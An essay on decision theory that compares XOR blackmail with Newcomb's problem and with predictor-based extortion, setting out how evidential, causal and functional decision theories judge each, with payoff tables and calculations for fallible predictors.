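# Whether XOR blackmail and Newcomb-style extortion are the same decision problem

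## XOR blackmail, Newcomb's problem and the theories that judge them

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that asks how a rational agent should choose when she can't be sure what will follow. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000, and she has no way to check. A letter then arrives from a predictor: someone who forecasts, perfectly or nearly so, what an agent will do, and acts on the forecast before she chooses. This predictor is greedy but has a strong reputation for honesty. He writes that he has found out whether there are termites, and that he sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

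- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter;
- there are termites, and she will not pay.

He then predicts her response, compares it with what he knows about the house, and sends or withholds the letter as the rule requires. Under the rule, he sends it when either "she has termites" or "she will pay" is true, but not both. Logicians call this an exclusive or, XOR for short, which gives the dilemma its name.

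The predictor has no control over whether the house has termites, and the $1,000 doesn't pay for an inspection or treatment. But paying is good news for someone who has received the letter, because recipients who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have infested ones. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, so she pays. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses by what her acts cause, so she refuses.

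Unlike an ordinary extortionist, the XOR blackmailer can't hurt people. But decision theorists also discuss extortionists who predict whether a victim would pay and use that prediction to decide whom to harm or threaten. As in XOR blackmail, the victims weigh a small payment against a large loss after someone has already predicted what they will do. Whether the two cases are the same decision problem depends on what counts as part of the problem, which differs between decision theories.

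### Where the letter came from

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) calls the case the Evidential Blackmail problem. (The paper began as a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) technical report, and later authors date it to 2015.) The victim is an artificial agent that invests in the stock market. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force out a chief executive and cost the agent $150 million. An AI researcher, famous for honesty, has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly. He finds out whether the scandal is real, then uses the XOR rule to decide whether to ask for $100 million. An EDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. The researcher knows this, so he can collect whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

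The termites and the current name came later. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced a draft by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, presented "XOR blackmail" as a new decision problem. That October, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) printed the termite letter in *Functional Decision Theory* and credited the dilemma to Soares and Fallenstein. Levinstein and Soares (2020) used nearly the same text in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

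When the name changed, the demand also fell from two-thirds of the possible loss to a thousandth of it, which makes paying look far more tempting. The new version also drops the 0.4% probability. The homeowner has only a rumour of termites, so anyone who wants to know how much a habit of paying costs on average first has to assume a probability for them.

Other wordings of the problem are not quite equivalent. In a wiki entry that Yudkowsky signs EY, the predictor writes only that exactly one of two statements is true: the reader will pay, or her building already has termites, which he did not put there. This wording requires any letter he sends to be true but doesn't require him to send one, whereas the standard rule makes him write to every refuser who has termites. (Yudkowsky also objects to the name, since this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.) Arbital's *Introduction to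 Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* has another version, in which the predictor vouches for "termites XOR I predicted you would pay". This change matters only if the predictor is fallible, because the letter can then be true even though its reader pays and has termites.

Before XOR blackmail, philosophers' stock counterexample to EDT was the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Ellery Eells defended EDT with the "tickle defence": an agent who can feel her own urge to smoke already has that evidence, so smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence fails in XOR blackmail. Even if the homeowner knows her own character perfectly, paying still correlates with a sound house, because the correlation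 comes from the predictor's rule and doesn't depend on a hidden urge. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also prefers XOR blackmail because the smoking lesion only works on an agent who is unsure of her own desires.

The case has held up fairly well as a criticism of EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, still think it counts against the theory, though they prefer their own example, in which a prisoner pays a dollar to rig a warning light. The prisoner only has to know that he will do the same thing each time he sees the light, so the example doesn't need an exotic predictor.

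### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the older puzzle behind XOR blackmail. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and put the million in box B if and only if he expected her to one-box.

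| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so yields exactly $1,000 more in either column, and nothing she does now can change which column she is in. The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. He is nearly always right, and if he was right about her, she either takes one box and gets a million (top left) or takes both and gets a thousand (bottom right).

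Writers call a problem with this feature "Newcomblike". *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a 2023 paper, defines Newcomblike problems as those in which an action is evidence about the world beyond anything the action causes. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* defines them as problems in which the choice correlates with the outcome through something other than the act's physical consequences, for instance because somebody is predicting the chooser. XOR blackmail fits both definitions because paying is evidence about whether the house has termites but has no effect on whether it does.

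### Three ways to suppose an act

The third theory is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

All three theories share one instruction: take the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They differ over what the agent should suppose when she imagines taking an act. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly rearranged, the value of an act *a* is:

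EDT: E( V | Obs = x, Act = a )

CDT: E( V | Obs = x, do(Act = a) )

FDT: E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )

V is the utility of the outcome, which these papers measure in dollars, and E is the expected value. The vertical bar means "given". Obs = x is what the agent has observed, such as the arrival of a letter, and Act is what she physically does. P is her set of probabilities. G is a graph of which things in the world depend on which others. Its arrows represent causes in CDT, and FDT adds arrows for logical dependence. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure when it runs on those probabilities, that graph and that observation. The operator *do* comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. Applying *do* to a variable means setting it by hand, recomputing everything downstream of it on the graph, and leaving the rest unchanged.

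Newcomb's problem shows what the differences amount to. There is no observation in it, so x drops out.

The EDT agent conditions on her act, as if she had just learned what she would do. Given that she one-boxes, the chance that box B is full is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently by mistake, since they give the right figure for the same calculation under FDT.) Given that she two-boxes, the chance that box B is full is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. However, the formula gives no value to an act that the agent is certain she won't perform, because she can't condition on something with probability zero.

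A CDT agent evaluates each act as an intervention. Her choice doesn't affect whether box B is full, so she assigns that the same probability p whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes whatever p is. If she knows herself well enough to realize that the predictor will have predicted this, p is about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, as the EDT agent does, but values one-boxing at only $10,000 because she still uses p = 0.01. The EDT agent values one-boxing at $990,000 because the box is full for about 99% of people who take one box.

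The FDT agent intervenes too, but on the output of her procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." When she supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she supposes a change in both her action and the forecast, because a competent predictor has in effect worked out the same output. The chance of a full box is then 0.99, and one-boxing is worth $990,000. When she supposes that the output is "both boxes", the chance is 0.01 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. These are the same figures the EDT agent gets, so she also takes one box.

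An FDT agent reaches that choice for a different reason. FDT relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Something subjunctively depends on an agent's decision procedure if it would differ were the procedure to give a different output, whether or not her act causes it. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and imagining one of them green changes nothing about the other. An EDT agent uses both kinds of correlation, while an FDT agent uses only the first. So if the predictor had filled the boxes by looking only at people's eye colour, an FDT agent who knew this would take both boxes, however well eye colour predicted people's choices.

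Isaacs and Levinstein compare the three theories by dividing the state of the world into what is downstream of the agent's choice and everything else, which they call upstream. An EDT agent lets her act change her probabilities for upstream facts, and a CDT agent does not. An FDT agent also leaves those probabilities alone, but she draws the line at her decision procedure instead of her bodily act, which moves a forecast of her choice from upstream to downstream. The termites are upstream in both cases, so CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay when they receive the letter, even though they disagree about which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

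FDT's obvious weak point is that it requires the agent to reason about what would be the case if a logical truth were false. If a procedure outputs "both boxes" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it outputs anything else means supposing a logical falsehood. MIRI compares this to asking how things would look if the largest integer in the set {1, 2, 3} were not 3. Nobody has a general method for drawing the graph G when it includes logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem matters little in the standard dilemmas, because it is clear from the story what the predictor's forecast depends on. It could matter more when the question is whether two dilemmas have the same dependencies, because comparing them requires first identifying them in each story.

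Newcomb's problem is also unsettled. One-boxers ask "Why ain'cha rich?", since they nearly always leave with the million. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a rational person can't be blamed for finding an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a predictable choice, however the person arrives at it. Against them, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) builds a concrete version of the problem that could plausibly occur, and argues that "Why ain'cha rich?" has as much force there against FDT as against CDT. The paper also moves in steps from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem, first through a lesion that affects people's decision rule and then through a predictor who makes the same forecast for everybody, and asks CDT's critics at which step they begin to reject its verdict. This is a good challenge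 because it makes them name the feature that matters. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that the field still has no unified language for modelling such cases. Levinstein and Soares don't rest their argument on Newcomb's problem, because intuitions about it are so strongly divided.

### Acts and policies

So far the agent has been evaluating acts, but she could evaluate policies instead. Soares and Fallenstein define a policy as a map from observations to actions. It is fixed before she observes anything. In XOR blackmail only one observation calls for a decision, so there are just two policies to compare, "pay if the letter comes" and "refuse if the letter comes".

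In many situations this changes nothing, because the best policy is to do whatever looks best once the facts are in. In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, however, the best policy differs from the act that looks best. Both boxes are transparent, and an infallible predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if he expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing B full. An agent who weighs acts, as EDT and CDT agents do, would take both boxes on seeing the million, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty for her, and she finds only the $1,000. An agent who follows the policy "take only box B if it is full" gets the million.

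Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing by policy can only help, because a policy can always copy whatever an agent would do after updating on what she sees, while the reverse isn't true. This is mathematically correct about the average result over everything the agent might have observed. But someone who already sees a full box or holds a letter can accept the math and still ask why she should choose by that average now. Much of the disagreement over blackmail by predictors is about this question.

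FDT belongs with the theories that evaluate policies. The formula above contains the observation x but doesn't condition on it. The agent uses x to identify which output of her procedure to vary, and she still considers that she might never have seen x if that output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT ranges over policies, although single acts give the same results for the dilemmas in their paper. Arbital's version of the formula uses policies from the start. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which FDT generalises, as MIRI explains.

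### What "Newcomb-style extortion" covers

"Newcomb-style extortion" isn't an established name for any one dilemma. None of the ten standard Newcomblike problems that Arbital lists is an extortion case, and the papers on blackmail by predictors use other names. The phrase fits at least two set-ups that work quite differently.

In the first, advance punishment, the predictor harms those he expects to refuse and spares those he expects to pay. By the time the victim decides, the harm has either happened or not, just as the money in Newcomb's problem is already either in the opaque box or not.

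In the second case, selective threat, the predictor threatens only those he expects to pay. Refusing then causes the harm. The standard example is Yudkowsky and Soares's "mechanical blackmail", in which a computer program will publish ruinous information unless the victim wires $1,000 in time.

Whether XOR blackmail is the same problem as Newcomb-style extortion therefore depends on which form of extortion is meant. Half of the comparison has been available from the beginning. A few pages after Evidential Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein describe a "Counterfactual Blackmail" problem with another trading agent, another honest researcher who can predict it, and the same sums. This researcher has written a virus that will crash the market and cost the agent at least $150 million unless it wires him $100 million within a day. The threat is selective, because he releases the virus only once he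 is quite sure that the agent will pay. Soares and Fallenstein wanted one case that embarrasses EDT and another that embarrasses CDT, and weren't asking whether the two problems match. The pair is still a useful test of that question, because the victim reads the same two figures in both messages. An EDT agent pays in both cases, while a CDT agent pays only for the virus, where the money prevents the loss.

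## What it means for two decision problems to be isomorphic

Decision theorists call two dilemmas isomorphic when one turns into the other after a change of names. They rarely add which features the change of names has to preserve. The scandal letter and the virus message, for instance, match well enough for an EDT agent to treat them alike, but not for a CDT agent. Two dilemmas can match in at least five respects:

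1. Payoffs. Write each dilemma as a table with a row for every act and a column for every state, a state being whatever else the outcome depends on. The tables match if some pairing of rows with rows and columns with columns turns every utility *u* in one into α*u* + β in the other, where α is positive.
2. Probabilities. The payoffs match, and so does the probability of each state given each act and everything the agent has observed.
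3. Causes. After renaming, the causal graphs have the same arrows and the same probabilities attached to them.
4. Subjunctive dependence. The same is true of the graph that FDT uses, which also has arrows from the agent's decision procedure to whatever other people compute or predict from it.
5. The game. The predictor counts as a second player, and his payoffs have to match too.

The α and β are there because multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes which act has the highest expected utility. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) gives the smoking lesion problem these utilities: 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for abstaining without cancer, −999 for smoking with cancer and −1,000 for abstaining with it. Adding 1,000 to each gives 1,001, 1,000, 1 and 0, which are the paper's payoffs for Newcomb's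 problem.

Rescaling preserves the ratios between differences in utility. *When to take one box, when to take two* relies on this when it lists the conditions for a true Newcomb problem. It says that if money has diminishing value for someone, adjusting the sums until the ratios are right restores the problem. The termite letter has the same ratio of the small sum to the large one as Newcomb's problem, but the original stock-market version of XOR blackmail does not. So the two versions don't strictly match even in payoffs, although each decision theory gives the same advice on both.

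### A test for mismatches

Each theory uses only part of this information. All three use the agent's payoffs. EDT combines them with probabilities, CDT with the causal graph and its probabilities, and FDT with the graph of subjunctive dependence, including the branches where the agent would have observed something else. None uses the predictor's payoffs, because they all take his rule as given.

A theory must therefore give the same verdict, after the renaming, on any two problems that match in everything it uses. CDT gives different verdicts on the scandal and the virus, so those cases must differ in payoffs or in causes. EDT gives the same verdict on both, but that doesn't show that they match, since a theory can give the same advice on two quite different problems.

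The test divides up the theories in the same way as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, which examines what kind of model each theory needs and how an agent could get it. An EDT agent needs only correlations, which she could estimate by watching similar agents face the same problem. A CDT agent needs to know what happens under intervention. In principle she could learn this from a randomized trial, provided that the predictor couldn't foresee which act the experimenter would assign. No known experiment would supply what FDT needs, so people who disagree about whether two dilemmas match in subjunctive dependence have to argue from how the dilemmas are described.

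### Renaming Newcomb's problem

The best worked example comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who build on an observation by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978. In their smoking lesion problem, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion leads to cancer 99% of the time, and people without it get cancer 1% of the time. They then rename the parts of Newcomb's problem:

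| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| She takes one box / both boxes | She abstains / smokes |
| She is disposed to take one box / both | She lacks / has the lesion |
| The predictor expects one box / both | She stays free of cancer / gets it |
| Box B is full / empty | She lives / dies |

EDT and CDT agents can both reuse their whole models. For the EDT agent, abstaining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same as one-boxing and two-boxing, so she abstains. For the CDT agent, smoking comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the chance of cancer, just as two-boxing did. The renaming idealizes the story, because in the model every smoker has the lesion, whereas in the story the lesion only makes people love smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a strong but imperfect correlation gives the same results.

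An FDT agent has to draw a new graph. In Newcomb's problem her decision procedure has arrows to both her act and the forecast. In the smoking lesion problem it has an arrow to her act but none to the cancer, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning. There is a further complication. The lesion affects what she enjoys, so it also determines which of two procedures she is running, and she can't tell which. Let *p* be the chance that she has the lesion and *q* the chance that she would smoke if she lacked it. For the agent who enjoys smoking, the two options are worth:

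Smoke: *p* × $11,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Abstain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, so she smokes. But in Newcomb's problem she takes one box, which corresponds to abstaining in the table. She chooses differently although the payoffs match, so the two problems must differ in subjunctive dependence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument that doesn't assume FDT. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, made before the predictor forecasts her choice, and one never to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. She accepts the first, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and rejects the second, because it does nothing for her health. The two problems can have the same causal graph if it begins at the moment of choice, when nothing the agent controls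 affects the forecast or the lesion. Including the earlier commitment as a variable adds an arrow to the forecast but not to the lesion. Whether two problems have the same causal structure therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes.

### Is XOR blackmail the smoking lesion problem again?

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, calls XOR blackmail an "isomorph" of a smoking lesion problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the two differ. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Casper means a modified smoking lesion in which an honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she lacks it and won't. Casper's version of the blackmail also involves a lesion: either the agent will send $100, or she has a lesion that will harm her later in life.

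Smoking corresponds to refusing, and abstaining to paying. After the announcement, anyone who smokes or refuses certainly has the lesion, and anyone who abstains or pays certainly doesn't. Smoking and refusing also bring the small gain. With suitable sums, the two problems have the same payoffs and probabilities, so an EDT agent has to treat them alike, and she abstains in one and pays in the other.

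Whether the two problems have the same causal structure is less clear. The lesion in Casper's smoking problem makes people want to smoke, while termites don't affect a homeowner's willingness to pay. Casper also gives no rule for when the predictor speaks. Under the blackmailer's rule, a homeowner who was going to respond differently would not have received the letter. In the smoking problem, an agent who was going to act differently might have heard nothing or some other true statement, and an FDT agent would need to know which.

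Each of the three theories gives matching verdicts on the ordinary smoking lesion problem and XOR blackmail. EDT abstains from smoking and pays the blackmailer, while CDT and FDT smoke and refuse to pay. A mismatch appears when we apply the test to an EDT agent who uses the tickle defence, because she smokes but still pays. So the problems differ in probabilities once her observations include her self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same split for an EDT agent who follows Richard Jeffrey's ratification rule, which permits only acts she would still favour if she were sure of choosing them. She can smoke, but the rule doesn't stop her paying.

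The correlations arise in different ways. The lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, so the two are correlated before the agent observes anything. Termites and a willingness to pay become correlated only when the agent learns that the letter was sent, because the letter is a common effect of the termites and the forecast.

Casper agrees that neither defence helps in XOR blackmail and attributes this to the perfect correlation. A perfect correlation is enough, since self-knowledge cannot weaken it. Self-knowledge might weaken the correlation if the predictor were fallible and worked only from traits that the agent can observe in herself. *When to take one box, when to take two* rules out the equivalent possibility in Newcomb's problem by requiring that nothing participants know, including their private thoughts while deliberating, should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy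 given either choice.

### Lewis and the Prisoners' Dilemma

The most famous claim of this kind is Lewis's (1979) argument in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that these two puzzles about rationality are "one and the same problem". In his version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two separated people may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other doesn't take the thousand. Each prisoner's payoff table is then identical to that of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice replacing the prediction. In both problems, the chooser can't affect whether she gets the million.

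Lewis treats the rest as "inessential trappings". The prediction could come after the choice, or never be made, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to predict the choice. Simulating the chooser is one such process. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other prisoner is in the same predicament as the chooser and may think in a similar way, so he is a rough simulation of the chooser.

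How reliable the process must be for EDT to recommend declining the thousand depends on the prizes. Let *a* be the chance that the process is right if she takes the thousand, *b* the chance that it is right if she declines, and *r* the ratio of the thousand to the million. In units of the million, taking is worth *r* + (1 − *a*) and declining is worth *b*. EDT therefore recommends declining when *a* + *b* is greater than 1 + *r*, that is, when the average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With Lewis's sums the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss, but it rises as the prizes become more equal. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example with prizes of $1,000 and $1,100, where the threshold is about 0.95. Below the threshold EDT and CDT agree, but Lewis is still willing to call the case a version of Newcomb's problem, because he requires only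 the payoffs and causal independence to match and lets the probabilities vary.

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that the probabilities matter. In his example, a prisoner is nearly certain that she and the other prisoner will both take the thousand, but for unrelated reasons. If she declined, he would probably take it anyway. An EDT agent would take the thousand in this case but decline it if the other prisoner were her psychological twin. By the test, the two cases differ in their probabilities, though they have the same payoffs and causal independence. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always expects two boxes is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer.

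Badici accepts Sobel's example but denies that it refutes Lewis, who was concerned with how similarly the prisoners reason, not how confident they are that they will choose alike. Badici also concedes that anyone who defines Newcomb's problem as requiring a conflict between the two ways of choosing can reject Lewis's thesis for some Prisoners' Dilemmas. This seems right, and it leaves little to dispute once both sides say which features have to match.

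José Luis Bermúdez also objects that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a game between two players, while Newcomb's predictor has no preferences over the outcomes and so isn't a player. Badici replies that the predictor prefers to be right. Steven Brams had shown in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975) that the payoffs of the Prisoners' Dilemma are a "symmetricized" version of those in Newcomb's problem. But Sobel argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991) that Newcomb's problem is a Prisoners' Dilemma only if the predictor has certain preferences, including a preference for correctly predicting one box over correctly predicting two. A predictor who only wants to be right lacks that preference, so Badici's reply makes him a player but doesn't make Newcomb's problem a Prisoners' Dilemma in Sobel's sense.

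Yudkowsky and Soares cite Lewis for a narrower claim, that Newcomb's problem is "decision-theoretically isomorphic" to a Prisoners' Dilemma between psychological twins. The claim holds for EDT, CDT and FDT. But *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* also considers a version of CDT in which the agent chooses her decision rule by its physical effects, before taking account of any observation. That agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because her rule affects the forecast. She defects against her twin, because both twins' rules come from the same source code and neither affects the other. So once the graph includes the decision rule, the two problems differ in their physical causal structure, though they still match in subjunctive dependence. *When to take one box, when to take two* also questions the match for more ordinary prisoners, arguing that their problem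 is closer to its "impersonal" Newcomb problem, where everybody gets the same forecast.

### Other formal comparisons

Yudkowsky and Soares make a second equivalence claim, about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. Dying costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000. If we add $1,001,000 to all her payoffs, being rescued and paying is worth $1,000,000, being rescued and not paying is worth $1,001,000, and dying is worth $1,000. These are the payoffs for taking one full box, taking both boxes when B is full, and taking both when B is empty. (Leaving the $1,000 behind when B is empty has no counterpart in the desert.)

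Yudkowsky and Soares use the match to criticize people who would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest that the framing has misled them. However, the driver gains $1,000 and the predictor gains nothing, so the dilemmas differ as games. A hitchhiker who feels she owes the driver something also has different payoffs from someone who only wants money.

Di Lavore and Román take a more abstract approach, using category theory. They represent a decision problem as a diagram with three parts: an environment, an agent who observes some of it and acts, and a process that calculates her utility and discards impossible combinations. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the process discards cases in which the forecast and the act differ, and the remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. This suits EDT, which uses correlations in the same way whatever their source. Di Lavore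 and Román leave the comparison with other theories to future work. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) extends the mathematics of observation and updating behind these diagrams.

Di Lavore and Román's treatment of transparent boxes shows how easily a formal model can change the problem. They conclude that an EDT agent takes one box, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she takes both. This is probably because Di Lavore and Román fix her act and keep the cases where the forecast agrees with it, without conditioning on what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares condition on her seeing a full box, after which she can learn nothing more about its contents from her act.

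*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* puts XOR blackmail and several versions of Newcomb's problem in a single framework, designed for an agent who faces the same problem repeatedly and learns from it. Repetition can also change the incentives. A homeowner who expects more letters might refuse to pay this time to discourage the next one, but she has no such motive if there will only ever be one letter. *When to take one box, when to take two* defines Newcomb's problem so that participants care only about the money they get in a single round, which excludes this motive.

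## XOR blackmail after the letter arrives

Suppose there will only ever be one letter, and the homeowner is now holding it. These are her possible losses:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| She refuses | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Adding $1,001,000 to every cell changes no theory's advice and gives:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | $1,000,000 | $0 |
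| She refuses | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the payoff table for Newcomb's problem. Paying is like taking only box B, refusing is like taking both boxes, and a sound house is like a full box B. So any argument that uses only the payoffs must support the corresponding choice in both problems.

### The chance of termites

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor and leave the fallible case as an exercise. That exercise shows how far the match with Newcomb's problem extends to probabilities.

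Let *p* be the chance of termites before any letter arrives, and *q* the chance that the predictor is right about how the homeowner would respond to a letter. Assume that *q* is the same for homeowners who would pay and those who would refuse, and that the predictor's mistakes don't depend on whether there are termites.

Someone who would pay can get a letter in two ways. Either her house is sound and he forecasts her correctly, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*, or she has termites and he gets her wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). Therefore:

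P(termites | letter, she pays) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

For someone who would refuse, the same reasoning gives:

P(termites | letter, she refuses) = *pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

The formulas are simpler as odds. Refusing multiplies the original odds of termites by *q*/(1 − *q*), and paying divides them by it. If *p* is 0.1 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the original odds are 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 99. The odds of termites are then 11 to 1 (91.7%) if she refuses and 1 to 891 (about 0.1%) if she pays.

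In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, the corresponding chances of an empty box are 99% and 1%. Setting the two pairs of formulas equal gives (1 − *q*)(1 − 2*p*) = 0. So the probabilities match exactly only if the predictor is perfect or termites are as likely as not. With *q* at 0.99, the figures for other values of *p* are:

| Chance of termites beforehand | If she pays | If she refuses | EDT value of paying | EDT value of refusing |
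|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 50% | −$1,102 | −$500,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 91.7% | −$2,121 | −$916,667 |
| 50% (as in Newcomb's problem) | 1% | 99% | −$11,000 | −$990,000 |

The mismatch arises because the blackmailer's forecast determines who gets a letter, whereas everyone in Newcomb's problem gets to choose. When termites are rare, most people who would refuse to pay have sound houses, and he writes to someone in that group only if he mistakes them for a payer. In the 10% row, he is wrong about 1% of all refusers but about 8.3% of those who get a letter.

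### Why one agent pays and the other refuses

An EDT agent pays in every row, by a wide margin. Facing a 99% accurate predictor, she would refuse only if the probability of termites were below about 1 in 100,000 or similarly close to 1. With a 10% chance of termites, she would pay even if the predictor were right only 50.2% of the time.

The original stock-market version requires a much more accurate predictor, because the researcher demands two-thirds of the possible loss and the scandal has only a 0.4% chance. If he were right 99% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance of scandal to just 28%. Even an EDT agent would then refuse, since she would expect to lose about $43 million by refusing and slightly over $100 million by paying. The researcher has to be right about 99.8% of the time before an EDT agent pays. Soares and Fallenstein therefore needed their assumption of perfect prediction,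 whereas the termite letter works with a mediocre predictor.

Let *t* be the chance, for a CDT agent who has received the letter, that she has termites. Her act doesn't affect *t*, so paying is worth −$1,000 − *t* × $1,000,000 and refusing is worth $1,000 more. Refusing therefore "dominates" paying, meaning that it is better whether or not she has termites. If she knows she is the refusing type, *t* is 0.917 in the example above. She should expect termites and call an exterminator, but she has no reason to pay the predictor.

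An EDT agent can reply that dominance is a good guide only if the state of the house doesn't depend on whether she pays. When the predictor is infallible, anyone holding a letter either pays and has a sound house or refuses and has termites. The other two cells are impossible, so she never compares −$1,001,000 with −$1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that dominance can't settle the dispute, because each theory has its own version of dominance. To say that one act is better "whatever else is true", an agent must first decide what to hold fixed while she imagines changing her act, and the theories disagree about that.

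Some FDT proponents also object to the CDT agent's reason for refusing. Suppose he has termites, refuses to pay, and is asked what would have happened if he had paid. He answers that the letter would still have come and he would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent in the same position answers that no letter would have come, because a different decision would have meant a different forecast. Here the forecast affects only whether the letter is sent, while in Newcomb's problem it determines how much money is in the opaque box. She therefore takes one box there but refuses to pay here, even when the payoffs and probabilities match exactly.

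### Self-knowledge and ratification

As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, neither the tickle defence nor Jeffrey's ratification rule stops an EDT agent from paying an infallible predictor. Even if learning more about herself changes how likely she thinks she is to pay, paying would still indicate the same thing.

The exception is an agent who is completely certain that she will refuse. She then gives paying a probability of zero, so she can't evaluate it and refuses by default. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the only way to stop an EDT agent from paying, and a poor one, because somebody else has to work out the right act and convince her that she will choose it. They cite James Joyce's objection that a theory that needs such help can't be the correct theory of rational choice.

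Allowing a tiny chance of a slip doesn't cure EDT's trouble with certainty, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with their "cosmic ray" problem. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is convinced that she normally takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence of a cosmic ray, so she takes the $1. The homeowner's slips don't help her either if the predictor foresees them. Paying by accident would still mean that her house was sound, so she would want the accident to happen, and then she might as well pay on purpose.

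Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent checks whether a decision still looks best once she has made it, which requires a gap between deciding and acting. Whether the rule stops her from paying depends on whether the predictor forecasts her decision or her action.

Suppose the blackmailer forecasts decisions perfectly but can't foresee slips in carrying them out. If the homeowner has decided to pay and holds a letter, her house is sound, and a slip into refusing would save her $1,000, so paying fails the ratification check. If she has decided to refuse, she has termites, and a slip into paying would waste $1,000. Refusing therefore passes, and it is the answer that critics of EDT consider correct.

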